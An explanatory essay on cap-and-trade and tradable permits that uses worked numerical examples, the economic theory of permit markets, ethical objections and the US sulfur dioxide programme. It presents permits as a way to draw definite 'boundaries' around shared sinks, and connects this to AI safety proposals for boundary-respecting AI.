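# Tradable permits and cap-and-trade: turning shared sinks and stocks into bounded entitlements

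## Why does a shared atmosphere leave a boundary-respecting AI without a line?

Cap and trade limits the use of something that nobody owns. A public authority fixes the total that all covered users may take or emit in a period (the cap) and divides that total into permits. Users can hold or trade the permits, and those who use more than their permits cover face a penalty. Governments have applied it to sulfur dioxide from American power stations, carbon dioxide in the European Union, sea fisheries and the water of Australian rivers.

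Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and groups, which roughly means not crossing into what is theirs without consent. Most people can say where the boundary of a body or a house is, but a boundary in the air is much harder to identify, and permit schemes are among the few devices that draw one.

### Open access, stocks and sinks

A resource is open access when anyone may use it and nobody can exclude anyone else. The atmosphere was open access for carbon dioxide emissions until governments began to limit them, and in much of the world it still is. *Securing the Environment and Securing States* (2008) notes that since Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons", scholars have widely accepted that open access leads to overuse and that property rights help to prevent it.

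A stock is a supply that people draw on, such as cod or groundwater, and they overuse it when they draw it down faster than it renews itself. A sink is a part of nature that absorbs waste, as the atmosphere and the oceans absorb carbon dioxide, and people overuse it when they add waste faster than the sink can absorb it. An inspector can weigh the cod in a fisherman's hold, but a factory keeps none of the carbon dioxide it emits, and the gas mixes with everyone else's until nobody can tell whose it was.

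Suppose 1,000 people share the air, and emitting one tonne is worth €10 to the emitter but costs each person, including the emitter, €0.05. The emitter gains €9.95, while the group as a whole loses €40, because the total harm is €50. If everyone emits a tonne, each person gains €10 and bears €50 of harm, so everyone is €40 worse off than if nobody had emitted. Yet nobody can gain by stopping alone, because they would give up €10 to save €0.05. The other 999 people would also find it hard to pay the emitter to stop. Together they lose €49.95, so they would benefit from paying about €10 to prevent the tonne, but each has only €0.05 at stake, which is less than the cost of mailing a letter to arrange the deal.

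### Boundaries as a constraint on AI

In a series of posts beginning in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch defined a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, collects his examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. In each case, influence passes mainly through a few channels, and the rest of the boundary blocks it.

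Critch's formal version uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside. A person's blanket consists of perception, which carries influence inward, and action, which carries it outward. It shields everything behind it, including the person's thoughts, and Critch calls this interior the viscera. Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and easier to point an AI at. Preferences show only indirectly, through behaviour, whereas several observers can often agree on a boundary by measuring how much information the variables on either side share. He wants the separation to be approximate, so that small crossings are acceptable. For example, he advises laughing if an electrician overhears the householder's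 phone call and adds a joke, even though this is strictly outside the job.

David Dalrymple (davidad) has based a safety plan, the Open Agency Architecture, partly on this notion. Operators keep a superintelligent system in a box and accept only plans for bounded tasks over a limited time that they can verify meet certain safety criteria. One criterion, which davidad stated in August 2023 and which Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes, is that a plan must not violate the natural boundaries of humans. This criterion draws on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which is that some set of features of possible futures exists that humans can understand, that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely if all of them were kept near zero, and that can feasibly be held at zero. His leading candidate for these features is boundary violations.

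The plan is attractive because its designers need not build much ethics into the machine. For example, according to a commentary on the plan that Lakin excerpts, the criterion would probably not let the system stop people dying of cancer, since cancer happens inside the blanket, but it could cover violence and pandemics.

Critch, one of the people behind the idea of boundaries, warns that by a boundary he does not "just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm". An emission limit, unlike skin, does not exist until someone legislates it. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an exchange between Lakin and davidad, Lakin suggests that clean water and clean air do not obviously fall within the boundaries they have in mind, and that someone would probably have to specify them separately. Davidad's only reply on this point is "agreed".

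A later proposal has a similar gap. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines a superintelligent system whose narrow job is to keep the peace between states. One commenter observes that on Earth, present property rights plus a ban on war would give the parties a reasonable fallback when negotiations fail, but that it is hard to say what the fallback is for unclaimed resources. The commenter was thinking of outer space, but the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide has also been unclaimed for most of history.

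### The dilemma of diffuse harm

One could draw the line at the skin and lungs instead of in the air, as an old libertarian argument does. Reason's *Who Owns It?* (1970) argues that free air belongs to no one, so polluting it destroys nobody's property, and the polluter is liable only if the pollution goes on to damage life or property. This approach depends on deciding what counts as a crossing at the skin.

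A tonne of carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and reaches everyone in a negligible dose. A rule against every boundary crossing without consent, however small, forbids emitting that tonne or any other amount. It apparently forbids even breathing out, and a reader of Lakin and davidad's exchange asks whether the carbon dioxide in his breath is all right. A rule that ignores crossings below some threshold permits the tonne, and also the next one, which does no more harm than the last. In the example, suppose the threshold is a cost of 1 to any one person. Each tonne costs each person a twentieth of that, so the rule permits all 1,000 tonnes, although together they cost each person 50.

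Critch's way of detecting boundaries seems to make the problem worse. It relies on shared information between the two sides, and one emitter's tonne carries almost no information about the state of any particular person's body, so applying the method to each tonne separately finds almost nothing.

The threshold could instead apply to the total dose that each person receives from all sources. Then the first 20 tonnes would be acceptable and the 21st would not, even though all 21 are physically alike. An AI about to emit a tonne would have to know how many tonnes others had already emitted, which it could not learn by studying human skin and lungs.

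In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick pictures each person as surrounded by a line in moral space that others may cross with that person's consent. He argues against forbidding all crossings without prior consent, because consent is sometimes impossible or very costly to get. The victim may be out of reach, or nobody may know beforehand who the victim will be. So he allows some crossings if the person who crosses pays compensation afterwards. He excludes acts such as assault, because people would live in fear of them even if they were sure of being compensated.

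He proposes that a polluting activity should go on if its benefits exceed its costs, including the pollution, and that those who benefit should compensate those who suffer. Airlines might pay to soundproof the houses near an airport. The tonne in the example fails this test because a gain of 10 cannot cover 49.95 in compensation. A tonne worth 60 to its emitter would pass, but a strict ban would stop it too.

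Nozick saw that small harms undermine a scheme that relies on victims suing polluters. A few neighbours who suffer serious damage can sue, but if a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on every person in the United States, it pays no one to sue, even though the total is large. If many polluters do the same, each victim may lose a significant sum without any single defendant being worth taking to court. Nozick suggests group suits, in which lawyers would earn their living from the money that victims fail to claim, though he does not present this as the solution. He also considers only pollution that lands on people's property, in which he includes their lungs. He expressly excludes unowned things that people benefit from, such as a clean sky, so his discussion leaves out much of the problem of a shared atmosphere.

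Nozick comes closer to the problem in his discussion of risk, where he notes that many acts may each carry too low a chance of harm to worry anybody and still be alarming together. Banning them all would be "unnecessarily stringent", he writes, because some could go ahead without ill consequence. Choosing which to allow, by taxing them or by judging which are valuable enough, requires a central apparatus, which a state of nature lacks. The natural-rights tradition cannot easily set a threshold of acceptable risk either, since it holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates a right. Nozick finds it difficult to imagine a principled place to draw the line.

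He also discusses tradable permits in a footnote, where he calls J. H. Dales's proposal to sell transferable rights to pollute "elegant" but regrets that it needs a central decision on the total amount of pollution. It is hard to see how he could avoid such a decision, given what he wrote about risk a few pages earlier.

In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) uses this difficulty to criticize the whole Lockean framework, which gives great weight to natural rights over one's person and property. He argues that such rights, applied to pollution, are so restrictive that they severely limit the freedom Lockeans want to protect. They may be too lax when applied to risk, because they do little to restrict exposing others to a danger that never causes actual damage. Railton considers several amendments and concludes that they generally raise more problems than they solve. He finds the picture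 of individuals "set apart by propertylike boundaries" a poor fit for beings connected through an environment.

That last phrase comes by way of Sobel (2012), *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, which also imagines that cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster manufacturing all give off a pollutant whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. Because the pollutant lands on their skin without their permission, it infringes their rights over their own bodies. If the size of a harm makes no difference to the strength of the right, as libertarians have traditionally held, then each itch needs as much justification as taking someone's spare kidney, and much of the world's economy would have to shut down. The economist Murray Rothbard came close to this position. His remedy for air pollution was to enjoin anyone from putting pollutants into the air, "Period". In a companion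 essay, *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel notes that strict self-ownership threatens to forbid any fire unless everyone it might affect consents.

To avoid this problem, Sobel recommends letting the size of an infringement count, and he grants that the view then loses its stringency. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* discusses a blunter version, on which trivial harms do not violate rights at all. It reports two objections by the political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen, one of which starts from the idea that something valuable can outweigh a minor boundary crossing.

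Weighing does give the right answer in the example. The total harm to the 1,000 people is 50 and the benefit is 10, so the tonne is not worth emitting. But the example supplies both numbers. For a real tonne, the AI would have to estimate the harm to billions of people and the benefit to its user, and then act on its own estimate. That is the kind of open-ended value judgement that a boundary criterion was meant to avoid. In the comments under Lakin's compilation, one participant wonders whether the theory needs a rule like "minimize net boundary violations", but backs away because that comes so close to utilitarianism.

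### What an engineered line must supply

If bodies and fences give no usable line for the air, people have to make one. Such a line is a convention, which makes it a social norm rather than a boundary under Critch's distinction. A reader of the exchange with davidad is less troubled by this, since property rights and municipal borders also vary with culture and local law, and designers could build systems to match whatever boundaries the law already protects. Whether permits would give an AI a definite line depends on the record of actual schemes, discussed later. The failures above show fairly directly what such a line would have to contain.

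A boundary-respecting AI needs a total, because no single tonne does noticeable harm and only the sum can be too large. In the example the total was 20 tonnes, which depended entirely on where someone had set the tolerable dose. The total must then be divided into shares, which is what permits do. Without shares, the 21st emitter can't tell that the 20 tonnes have already been used. A user with a share of two tonnes can check its own emissions against that figure and ignore what the other 999 people are doing.

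The shares need identified holders. Otherwise two emitters can each believe that the same tonne is theirs, and a third has nobody to ask for permission to use it. Once the tonne has a recorded holder, using it without permission begins to look like taking something from someone's yard, the sort of act a boundary criterion can handle.

Measurement matters more for a sink than for a stock. Nobody can weigh a factory's past emissions as an inspector weighs a catch, so someone has to meter the chimney at the time or calculate the emissions from the fuel used.

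The last requirement is a sanction large enough to deter. On Nozick's account of deterrence, a person who crosses a boundary keeps the gain G with probability 1 − p and is caught with probability p, so the sanction deters only if p times the loss from being caught exceeds (1 − p) × G. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the emitter who gains 10 from a tonne has an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and deterrence requires a loss of more than 90 when caught. Fully compensating the other 999 people takes only 49.95, an expected loss of about 5, so the tonne is still worth emitting.

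## How does a cap turn a shared resource into definite shares?

A permit scheme sets a total, divides it into shares, assigns the shares to holders, measures what they use and penalises those who exceed their shares, in roughly that order. Such a scheme would have been inconceivable in the first half of the twentieth century, according to *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading* (2002), because the legal and technical apparatus did not exist and most people did not see a release of smoke as a transaction that anyone should measure.

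### The procedure

The authority first chooses a unit that inspectors can count. Each unit should do the same harm, since otherwise a trade between two users changes the total damage. A tonne of carbon dioxide can be counted, and it does the same harm wherever it is emitted because it spreads throughout the atmosphere. Tons of sulfur dioxide are only roughly equivalent, because a ton does more harm in some places than in others.

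The authority sets the cap, issues permits up to that number, and records each one in a registry under its holder's name. A sale moves a permit from one account to another without changing the total.

The American sulfur dioxide programme, created by Congress in 1990, illustrates the remaining steps. Tietenberg's *The Evolution of Emissions Trading* describes how each allowance lets a power company emit one ton in a given year or a later one. At the end of the year, an audit compares the company's emissions with its allowances. A company that has emitted more than its allowances cover pays a penalty for every excess ton and forfeits the same number of allowances from the following year.

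The forfeiture restores the cap a year late and takes back what the company saved by not buying permits, so the fine has to provide the deterrent. By the earlier formula, if a permit costs €60, a fine of €7 a tonne is enough when inspectors catch nine overruns in ten, but the fine must exceed €540 when they catch only one in ten. Tietenberg (2003), in *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons*, credits the programme's full compliance to the combination of continuous monitors at every covered utility and stiff penalties. He also warns that regulators may never impose an unrealistically high penalty, and that companies will fight it on appeal. Improving monitoring is therefore usually safer than raising the fine.

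### Where the idea came from

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if the law made rights to use a resource explicit and transferable, a market could price those rights and move them to whoever gained most from them. Thomas Crocker applied the idea to air pollution in 1966. Under his scheme, a polluter would buy separate permits for each region its smoke reached, in proportion to its effect there, and perhaps for each season or time of day (Banzhaf 2020, *A History of Pricing Pollution*).

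In 1968 John Dales proposed a simpler scheme, which Nozick called elegant and which carbon markets mostly follow. A water board would issue a fixed number of rights, each to discharge one ton of waste, and dischargers would trade them one for one. Dales expected this to cost less to police than ordinary regulation. It would also make water quality more certain than a charge on waste would, because the board would have to find the right charge by trial and error.

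Historians disagree about how much either man owed to Coase, whose own examples were more like bargains between two neighbours. Banzhaf thinks the association is fair, partly because Coase was proud to accept the credit.

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, formalized the idea. He started from the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that markets could in theory handle pollution if each combination of polluter, victim and type of harm counted as a separate commodity. But each of these markets would have only one buyer and one seller, so competition could not set a price. The 1,000 people in the earlier example would need 999,000 such markets. Permits avoid this problem because they don't specify who harms whom. Every emitter needs the same kind of permit, so many buyers can trade with many sellers.

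This simplification leaves the victims mostly out of the market, so the cap has to reflect their interests. Dales accepted this. He described his market as one-way communication, which conveys the government's chosen total to users but gives the government no information about whether that total was right.

### The cheapest way to meet a cap

Let user *i* emit *eᵢ* tonnes when nothing limits it, and let *Cᵢ(rᵢ)* be its cost of cutting *rᵢ* tonnes. If the cap is *K*, the users together must cut at least *R* = Σ*eᵢ* − *K*. The cost problem is to

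minimise Σ*Cᵢ(rᵢ)* subject to Σ*rᵢ* ≥ *R*.

At the least-cost solution, every user that makes a partial cut has the same marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne. If one user could cut another tonne for €40 while a second was spending €120 on its last one, shifting that tonne of cuts from the second to the first would save €80 without changing the total cut.

A market reaches this point without anyone solving the problem. A user that received *qᵢ* permits free and faces a permit price *p* has a total bill of

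*Cᵢ(rᵢ)* + *p*(*eᵢ* − *rᵢ* − *qᵢ*).

Cutting one more tonne adds the user's marginal cost to this bill and subtracts the permit price *p*, so the user keeps cutting until the two are equal. Since all users face the same price, they end with the same marginal cost, and the price settles where they want exactly as many permits as the cap allows. William Baumol and Wallace Oates had proved the corresponding result for a uniform charge in 1971, as *Efficiency without optimality* recounts.

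The regulator never has to learn what it costs any firm to cut emissions. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) point out in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* that a regulator that knew every firm's costs would hardly need a market, since it could give each firm the right number of permits.

Suppose firms A and B each emit 100 tonnes and the cap is 120, so they must cut 80 between them. The marginal cost of A's cuts is *a* euros when it has cut *a* tonnes, and B's is 3*b* when it has cut *b*. Their total costs are *a*²/2 and 3*b*²/2. If a regulation makes each cut 40 tonnes, A spends €800 and B €2,400, for a total of €3,200. A's last tonne cost €40 and B's cost €120, so both could gain if B paid A to make some of its cuts.

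Now suppose each firm receives 60 permits and can trade them. The marginal costs are equal when *a* = 3*b*. Since *a* + *b* = 80, A cuts 60 tonnes, B cuts 20 and the price is €60. The cuts cost A €1,800 and B €600, a total of €2,400. A now emits 40 tonnes, so it sells its 20 spare permits to B for €1,200. A's net cost is therefore €600, which is €200 less than under equal cuts. B pays €600 for its own cuts and €1,200 for permits, a total of €1,800, which is €600 less than under equal cuts. The two gains add up to the €800 saved by trading.

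### Does it matter who gets the permits first?

The free permits *qᵢ* in the formula for a user's bill reduce what the user pays but do not change how much use it is profitable to cut. Using a free permit means giving up the €60 it would sell for, so it costs the user as much as buying one. The initial allocation therefore does not affect the final pattern of use, but it strongly affects the distribution of money.

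| How the 120 permits start out | A emits | B emits | A's net cost | B's net cost | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 each, no trade | 60 | 60 | €800 | €2,400 | 0 |
| 60 each, with trade | 40 | 80 | €600 | €1,800 | 0 |
| All 120 to A, with trade | 40 | 80 | gains €3,000 | €5,400 | 0 |
| All sold at auction | 40 | 80 | €4,200 | €5,400 | €7,200 |

Montgomery showed that the total cost of the cuts does not depend on who first receives the permits. VoxEU's *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians* calls this the independence property. It appeals to politicians because they can hand out permits to win votes or to be fair without making the cuts more expensive.

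It holds only if users try to minimise their costs, no holder is large enough to move the price, and trading is cheap. Suppose that brokers and paperwork add €40 to the buyer's cost for each permit. If A starts with all the permits, A cuts 50 tonnes and B cuts 30. If B starts with them, A cuts 70 and B cuts 10. In both cases their marginal costs stay €40 apart, because further trading would cost more than it saved. Each firm therefore ends up with more permits when it starts with them.

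The tonnes must also be interchangeable. Where location matters, Montgomery proved that the market reaches the cheapest outcome from any initial allocation if each permit allows a given concentration of pollution at a given place, much like Crocker's permits. For permits to emit a quantity, he found that the market reaches that outcome only if the initial allocation meets a very restrictive condition. Krupnick and colleagues attributed this restriction to his rule that no trade may raise pollution at any point. They showed that the initial allocation does not affect the outcome if trades only have to keep pollution at every point within the legal standard.

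### Past use, benchmarks and auctions

Most schemes have given permits away in proportion to past use, a practice known as grandfathering. Tietenberg thinks this was politically necessary, at least up to 2003, because existing users can often block a scheme and future users cannot. But a new firm must buy every permit it needs while its established rivals get them free, and in air pollution control this has slowed the arrival of cleaner plants. Users who see the rule coming also have a reason to use more of the resource beforehand to qualify for more permits, which damages it just before protection begins.

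Under a benchmark, the authority instead sets a firm's permits by multiplying its output by a standard rate of emissions. Suppose the benchmark for steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. For each tonne of steel, a mill that emits 2 tonnes has to buy half a permit, while a mill that emits 1 tonne has half a permit to sell. If the authority had allocated permits by past use, it would have given more to the dirtier mill.

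The effect of free permits depends on which year's output the authority counts. If it uses a fixed past year, the permits are a lump sum and independence holds. If it uses current output, each extra tonne of steel earns 1.5 free permits, worth €90 at a price of €60. The dirtier mill bears a carbon cost of €30 on that tonne instead of €120. It still has the full incentive to clean up its process, but steel stays cheaper than its emissions would justify, so customers have less reason to use something else. Governments may accept this to stop mills from moving abroad.

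An auction treats old and new firms alike and requires no record of past use. It also raises money, and if the government uses the money to cut other taxes, the policy can cost the economy much less. Tietenberg reports evidence that only a fraction of the auction revenue is needed to compensate existing users in full, which is plausible because firms pass much of the permit price on to their customers. If so, a government that gives every permit away overpays for the firms' support.

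Some authorities have used the initial allocation for fairness, which Montgomery's theorem suggests they can do without making the scheme less efficient. A 1992 programme in the Bering Sea, for example, reserved 7.5 per cent of the pollock quota for remote Alaskan villages. But Tietenberg finds that past users nearly always get the permits. Governments then try to protect fairness by restricting who may sell to whom, which reduces efficiency.

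### Fixed amounts or percentages

A permit can cover a fixed amount or a percentage of whatever the cap turns out to be. Emission schemes generally use a fixed number of tonnes, while fisheries generally use percentages because fish numbers change and biologists revise their estimates.

Suppose the total allowable catch is 1,000 tonnes and a boat owner holds a permit for 10 tonnes. After a bad year, the stock can sustain a catch of only 600 tonnes. If permits are for fixed tonnages, the authority must buy back 400 tonnes of permits, cancel them and face lawsuits, or allow overfishing. If the owner's permit is instead for 1 per cent of the total allowable catch, it automatically falls to 6 tonnes. New Zealand began with tonnages and later changed to percentages.

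Defining a permit as a percentage of the season's total moves the risk of a bad year from the public to the holder. The holder also does not know how many tonnes the permit covers until the authority announces that total. Some fisheries and water systems therefore create two rights, a lasting share and a yearly amount calculated from it. A fisherman who falls ill can sell this year's amount and keep the share.

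### Banking

Banking lets a user keep unused permits for a later period. Suppose the cap for the two firms is 120 tonnes this year and 80 next year. Without banking, they cut 80 tonnes this year at a permit price of €60 and 120 tonnes next year at €90, for a total cost of €7,800. With banking, they can save money by cutting more this year, when cutting costs less. If we ignore interest, they cut 100 tonnes each year at a permit price of €75, for a total cost of €7,500. Emissions over the two years are 200 tonnes either way.

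Borrowing, the reverse of banking, lets a user emit now against future permits. Standard theory recommends allowing both, but in 2003 Tietenberg knew of no scheme that did so without restriction. The sulfur dioxide programme allowed only banking. An authority has reason to be cautious about borrowing, since a firm may go bankrupt before it repays.

With banking, the cap limits the total over several years rather than the amount in each year. In the example, the firms legally emit 100 tonnes in the second year under a cap of 80. The timing hardly matters for carbon dioxide, because the gas accumulates over many decades. But it does matter for a pollutant that is dangerous above a certain daily level, or for fish that must breed this year, and a limit on the total over several years would not prevent the harm.

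### A limit on quantity or a price

An authority could instead charge for each tonne and leave the quantity to users. If it knew everyone's costs, the choice would make no difference, since a charge of €60 would also lead A and B to cut 80 tonnes. In a 1974 article, "Prices vs. Quantities", the economist Martin Weitzman compared charges and caps when the authority is unsure of the costs.

Treated as one industry, A and B have a marginal cost of €0.75*Q* per tonne when they have cut *Q* tonnes. Suppose the true marginal cost is equally likely to be €15 higher or €15 lower than this, and the authority must choose its policy before it finds out which. Under the cap, the industry cuts 80 tonnes either way, and the price is €75 if costs are high or €45 if they are low. Under the charge, the price stays at €60, and the industry cuts 60 tonnes if costs are high or 100 if they are low.

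The better policy depends on how quickly the benefit of further cuts falls. If every tonne avoided is worth €60, the charge gives the ideal result in both cases. The cap makes the firms cut 20 tonnes too many when costs are high and 20 too few when they are low, which wastes €150 either way. If instead each tonne avoided is worth €3 less than the one before, with the 80th worth €60, as might happen near a dangerous threshold, the cap wastes only €30. The charge then wastes €480 because it lets emissions move far from the safe level.

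Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a charge over a cap is

Δ = σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²,

where *c* is the slope of marginal cost, *b* is how steeply the marginal benefit falls and σ² is the variance of the error about costs. The formula assumes that both lines are straight and that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about benefits. In the example *c* is 0.75 and σ² is 225, so Δ is +150 when *b* is 0 and −450 when *b* is 3.

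Many economists have concluded that a charge suits carbon dioxide better, because one year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air, so each ton cut that year brings nearly the same benefit. But this comparison concerns only efficiency. A charge sets no total and assigns no shares, and users may emit as much as they pay for. Anyone who needs a definite limit therefore has a reason to prefer a cap, even where it costs more.

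Some schemes combine a cap with a fee by letting users pay a set amount instead of surrendering permits once the permit price passes a threshold. While the fee applies, total use can exceed the cap. Los Angeles did something similar in its market for nitrogen and sulfur oxides after a surge in electricity demand brought old, dirty power plants back into heavy use and permit prices soared. The regulator charged a fee per ton and spent the proceeds on further reductions.

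### Selling a right to do wrong

In a 1994 article, "Selling Environmental Indulgences", the philosopher Robert Goodin compared pollution charges and permits to the medieval Church's indulgences. On this analogy, the state is selling what is not its to sell, and a payment cannot turn a wrong into a right. The philosopher Michael Sandel made a related case in a 1997 *New York Times* article, "It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute". He distinguished a fine, which expresses a community's judgement that an act is wrong, from a fee, which is only a price. A rich hiker who drops a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the fine as the cost of a convenience ignores that distinction. Sandel argued that trade in pollution removes the stigma that pollution deserves and lets rich countries buy their way out of a sacrifice that all should share.

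One reply is that ordinary regulation also permits pollution, up to a limit on each plant, and charges nothing for it. If selling permission to emit a tonne is wrong, giving it away is hardly better. Sandel later softened his objection, accepting in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing out, but that emitting too much is.

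If using a shared resource is wrong only in excess, someone has to decide how much use is excessive, and a cap sets that limit. Under a well-chosen cap, a firm does nothing wrong by staying within its permits, and it pays a real fine if it exceeds them.

The reply fails when the cap is too loose. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set national limits relative to 1990 emissions. Russia's and Ukraine's economies had shrunk since then, so both had spare permits to sell. A country that bought them could emit more without the seller doing anything to reduce its own emissions, so the comparison with indulgences seems fair in this case.

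The complaint about ownership is harder to settle. Tietenberg describes a long-standing environmentalist view that the air, the water and the fish belong to the people and should never become private property. Crocker, by contrast, thought making emitters bear all the costs of clean air was no more justified than making those who breathe it bear all the costs of dirty air. If the air belongs to the public, an auction is easier to defend than free permits, because users then pay the owners. In the table, free allocation gives the two firms permits worth €7,200 that an auction would have sold for the public's benefit. But an auction would not satisfy people who think no price could justify transferring public property to private owners.

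Dales suggested that conservation groups could buy rights and leave them unused, and he looked forward to a "civilized 'war with dollars'" between them and the polluters. Groups could do this with American sulfur dioxide allowances. But opponents of pollution must pay to prevent what they consider a wrong, and everyone who breathes the cleaner air benefits whether or not they contributed. Crocker expected this free riding to keep such purchases small, and thought it justified public intervention.

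## What did the US sulfur dioxide market achieve, and why did it collapse?

By the late 1980s, acid rain seemed to be damaging forests and lakes in the northeastern United States. Most of it came from coal-fired power stations, whose sulfur dioxide turns into sulfuric acid in the atmosphere. Earlier regulation had made the problem worse, as Schmalensee and Stavins recount in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012). To meet the local air standards of the 1970s, power companies built more than 400 tall smokestacks, which kept the air nearby clean but sent the gas high enough to fall as acid tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

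### The rules of the programme

In Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress set out to cut national emissions by 10 million tons a year from their 1980 level. Phase I, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. Phase II began in 2000 and covered about 3,200 units, nearly the whole fossil-fuelled fleet. It capped their emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980.

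The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave away almost all the allowances. In Phase II, a generating unit received allowances for 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel it had burned in a typical year between 1985 and 1987. A unit that had burned 30 trillion Btu of fuel a year therefore received 18,000 one-ton allowances. EPA held back 2.8 per cent of allowances for a yearly auction so that new power stations could buy them.

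Companies could save unused allowances for later years, and they paid a fine of $2,000 for each ton their allowances did not cover. Congress wrote the fine into the statute and made it automatic, which *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) describes as new. In 2002, when an allowance for one ton cost about $160, the fine was large enough to deter cheating even if inspectors caught only one overrun in 12. Continuous monitors in the smokestacks caught nearly all overruns.

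The cap had a weaker basis because nobody had credible estimates of the benefits at different levels. Officials instead looked for the point where further cuts would become much more expensive. The cuts also had to be large enough to win over environmental groups and honour a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush.

### Emissions and costs

Emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, a drop of 36 per cent, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25 per cent. Emissions did not fall to the cap of 8.95 million tons until 2007, seven years after it took effect, because companies had cut more than required in Phase I and were using the allowances they had banked.

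Schmalensee and Stavins put the savings over conventional regulation at 15 to 90 per cent. The range is wide because researchers compared the programme with different hypothetical regulations and in different years. The cost was also far below the forecasts. In 1990 EPA expected the programme to cost $6.1 billion a year by 2010, but by 1998 two research organisations had lowered the estimate to $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion.

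Studies of what companies actually did are less favourable to trading. One found that compliance in 1995 and 1996 cost slightly more than it would have under a uniform limit on emission rates. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, examined 2002, when the programme was fully running. They used companies' actual choices of coal and equipment to estimate what 761 older coal units would have done under a uniform limit that allowed the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million, or roughly 20 per cent of those units' compliance costs, whereas earlier studies had predicted savings of $784 million to $1.92 billion a year for Phase II.

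Part of the shortfall came from scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from flue gas. Companies had installed them at 14 of these units after 1995, paying $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when they could have bought an allowance for $160. The $200 million estimate is still a lower bound. It leaves out gains from banking, and companies had not yet had to make the deepest cuts, where trading saves most.

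Cheaper rail freight also helped reduce emissions. A federal commission set freight rates until laws of 1976 and 1980 let the railways set their own. By 1993 the average cost of carrying coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to power stations in the Midwest had fallen by more than half. This coal is low in sulfur, so emissions from the units the programme later covered were already falling between 1985 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the reductions in the early years to the railways and two thirds to the programme.

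Cheaper coal would have made conventional regulation cheaper too, so the savings cannot all be credited to trading. But a rule that required a scrubber at every power station would have given companies no reason to switch coal. Under the programme, 52 per cent of the Phase I units relied mainly on switching or blending coal, and they made 59 per cent of the cuts. Only about 10 per cent installed scrubbers.

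### Benefits nobody had planned for

When Congress passed the law, some studies expected its benefits to roughly equal its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefits came from reducing fine sulfate particles, which form from sulfur dioxide in the air and can kill people who breathe them. Most of the evidence for this harm emerged in the decade after 1990. Lakes and forests accounted for little of the benefit, and they recover from acid much more slowly than people had thought.

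The same evidence implied that the cap was far too loose. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate that the 10.2 million tons emitted in 2002 caused about 21,000 deaths and $120 billion of damage to health, or nearly $12,000 a ton. If a life is worth $2 million instead of the $6 million they assume, the figure is still about $4,500. An allowance cost $160, so companies could have avoided another ton for a small fraction of the harm it did. Dales had described his market as one-way communication, and here regulators could see from the price that further cuts were cheap but had no legal way to respond. A company could know exactly how much it was allowed to emit, and comply fully, under a limit that bore little relation to the damage.

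### Why it matters where a ton is emitted

The programme let any two companies trade allowances ton for ton, wherever they were. Suppose a ton of sulfur dioxide does $3,000 of harm in Wyoming and $15,000 in Pennsylvania, where more people breathe the particles, and avoiding it costs $100 in Wyoming and $250 in Pennsylvania. If a company in Pennsylvania buys an allowance from one in Wyoming, total emissions stay the same and the two companies save $150 between them, but the public suffers another $12,000 of harm.

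The real market tended to produce trades of this kind. Low-sulfur coal comes mostly from the West, so western units could cut emissions more cheaply and sold allowances to units in the East, where most of the people lived.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues measured the effect with a model that traces sulfur from each power station to the particles in each county's air, and then to deaths. They compared actual emissions in 2002 with a case in which each unit emitted only what its own allowances covered, including any saved allowances it used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases. Trading increased the damage to health by $2.1 billion, or 1.8 per cent, and caused an estimated 386 additional deaths. A different estimate of how deadly the particles are raises the number of deaths to 638, and a lower value on each life reduces the damage to $750 million, but trading did harm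 in every version.

Compared with the uniform limit, however, trading reduced damage from the 761 older units by $170 million. The two results are compatible because this comparison leaves out the harm done by moving other units' allowances east. The older units emitted about 7 million tons in 2002 but had received allowances for only 5 million, and they bought two thirds of the difference from other units. The uniform limit also let them emit 7 million tons.

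According to the study, the $200 million saving and the $2.1 billion of damage are not directly comparable, because the saving covers 761 units and the damage covers every unit in the programme. The difference between them therefore does not show that trading was a mistake. The additional damage is also small compared with the programme's total benefits. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading created no significant "hot spots" of sulfur dioxide, which is consistent with a small increase in particles spread across many crowded counties.

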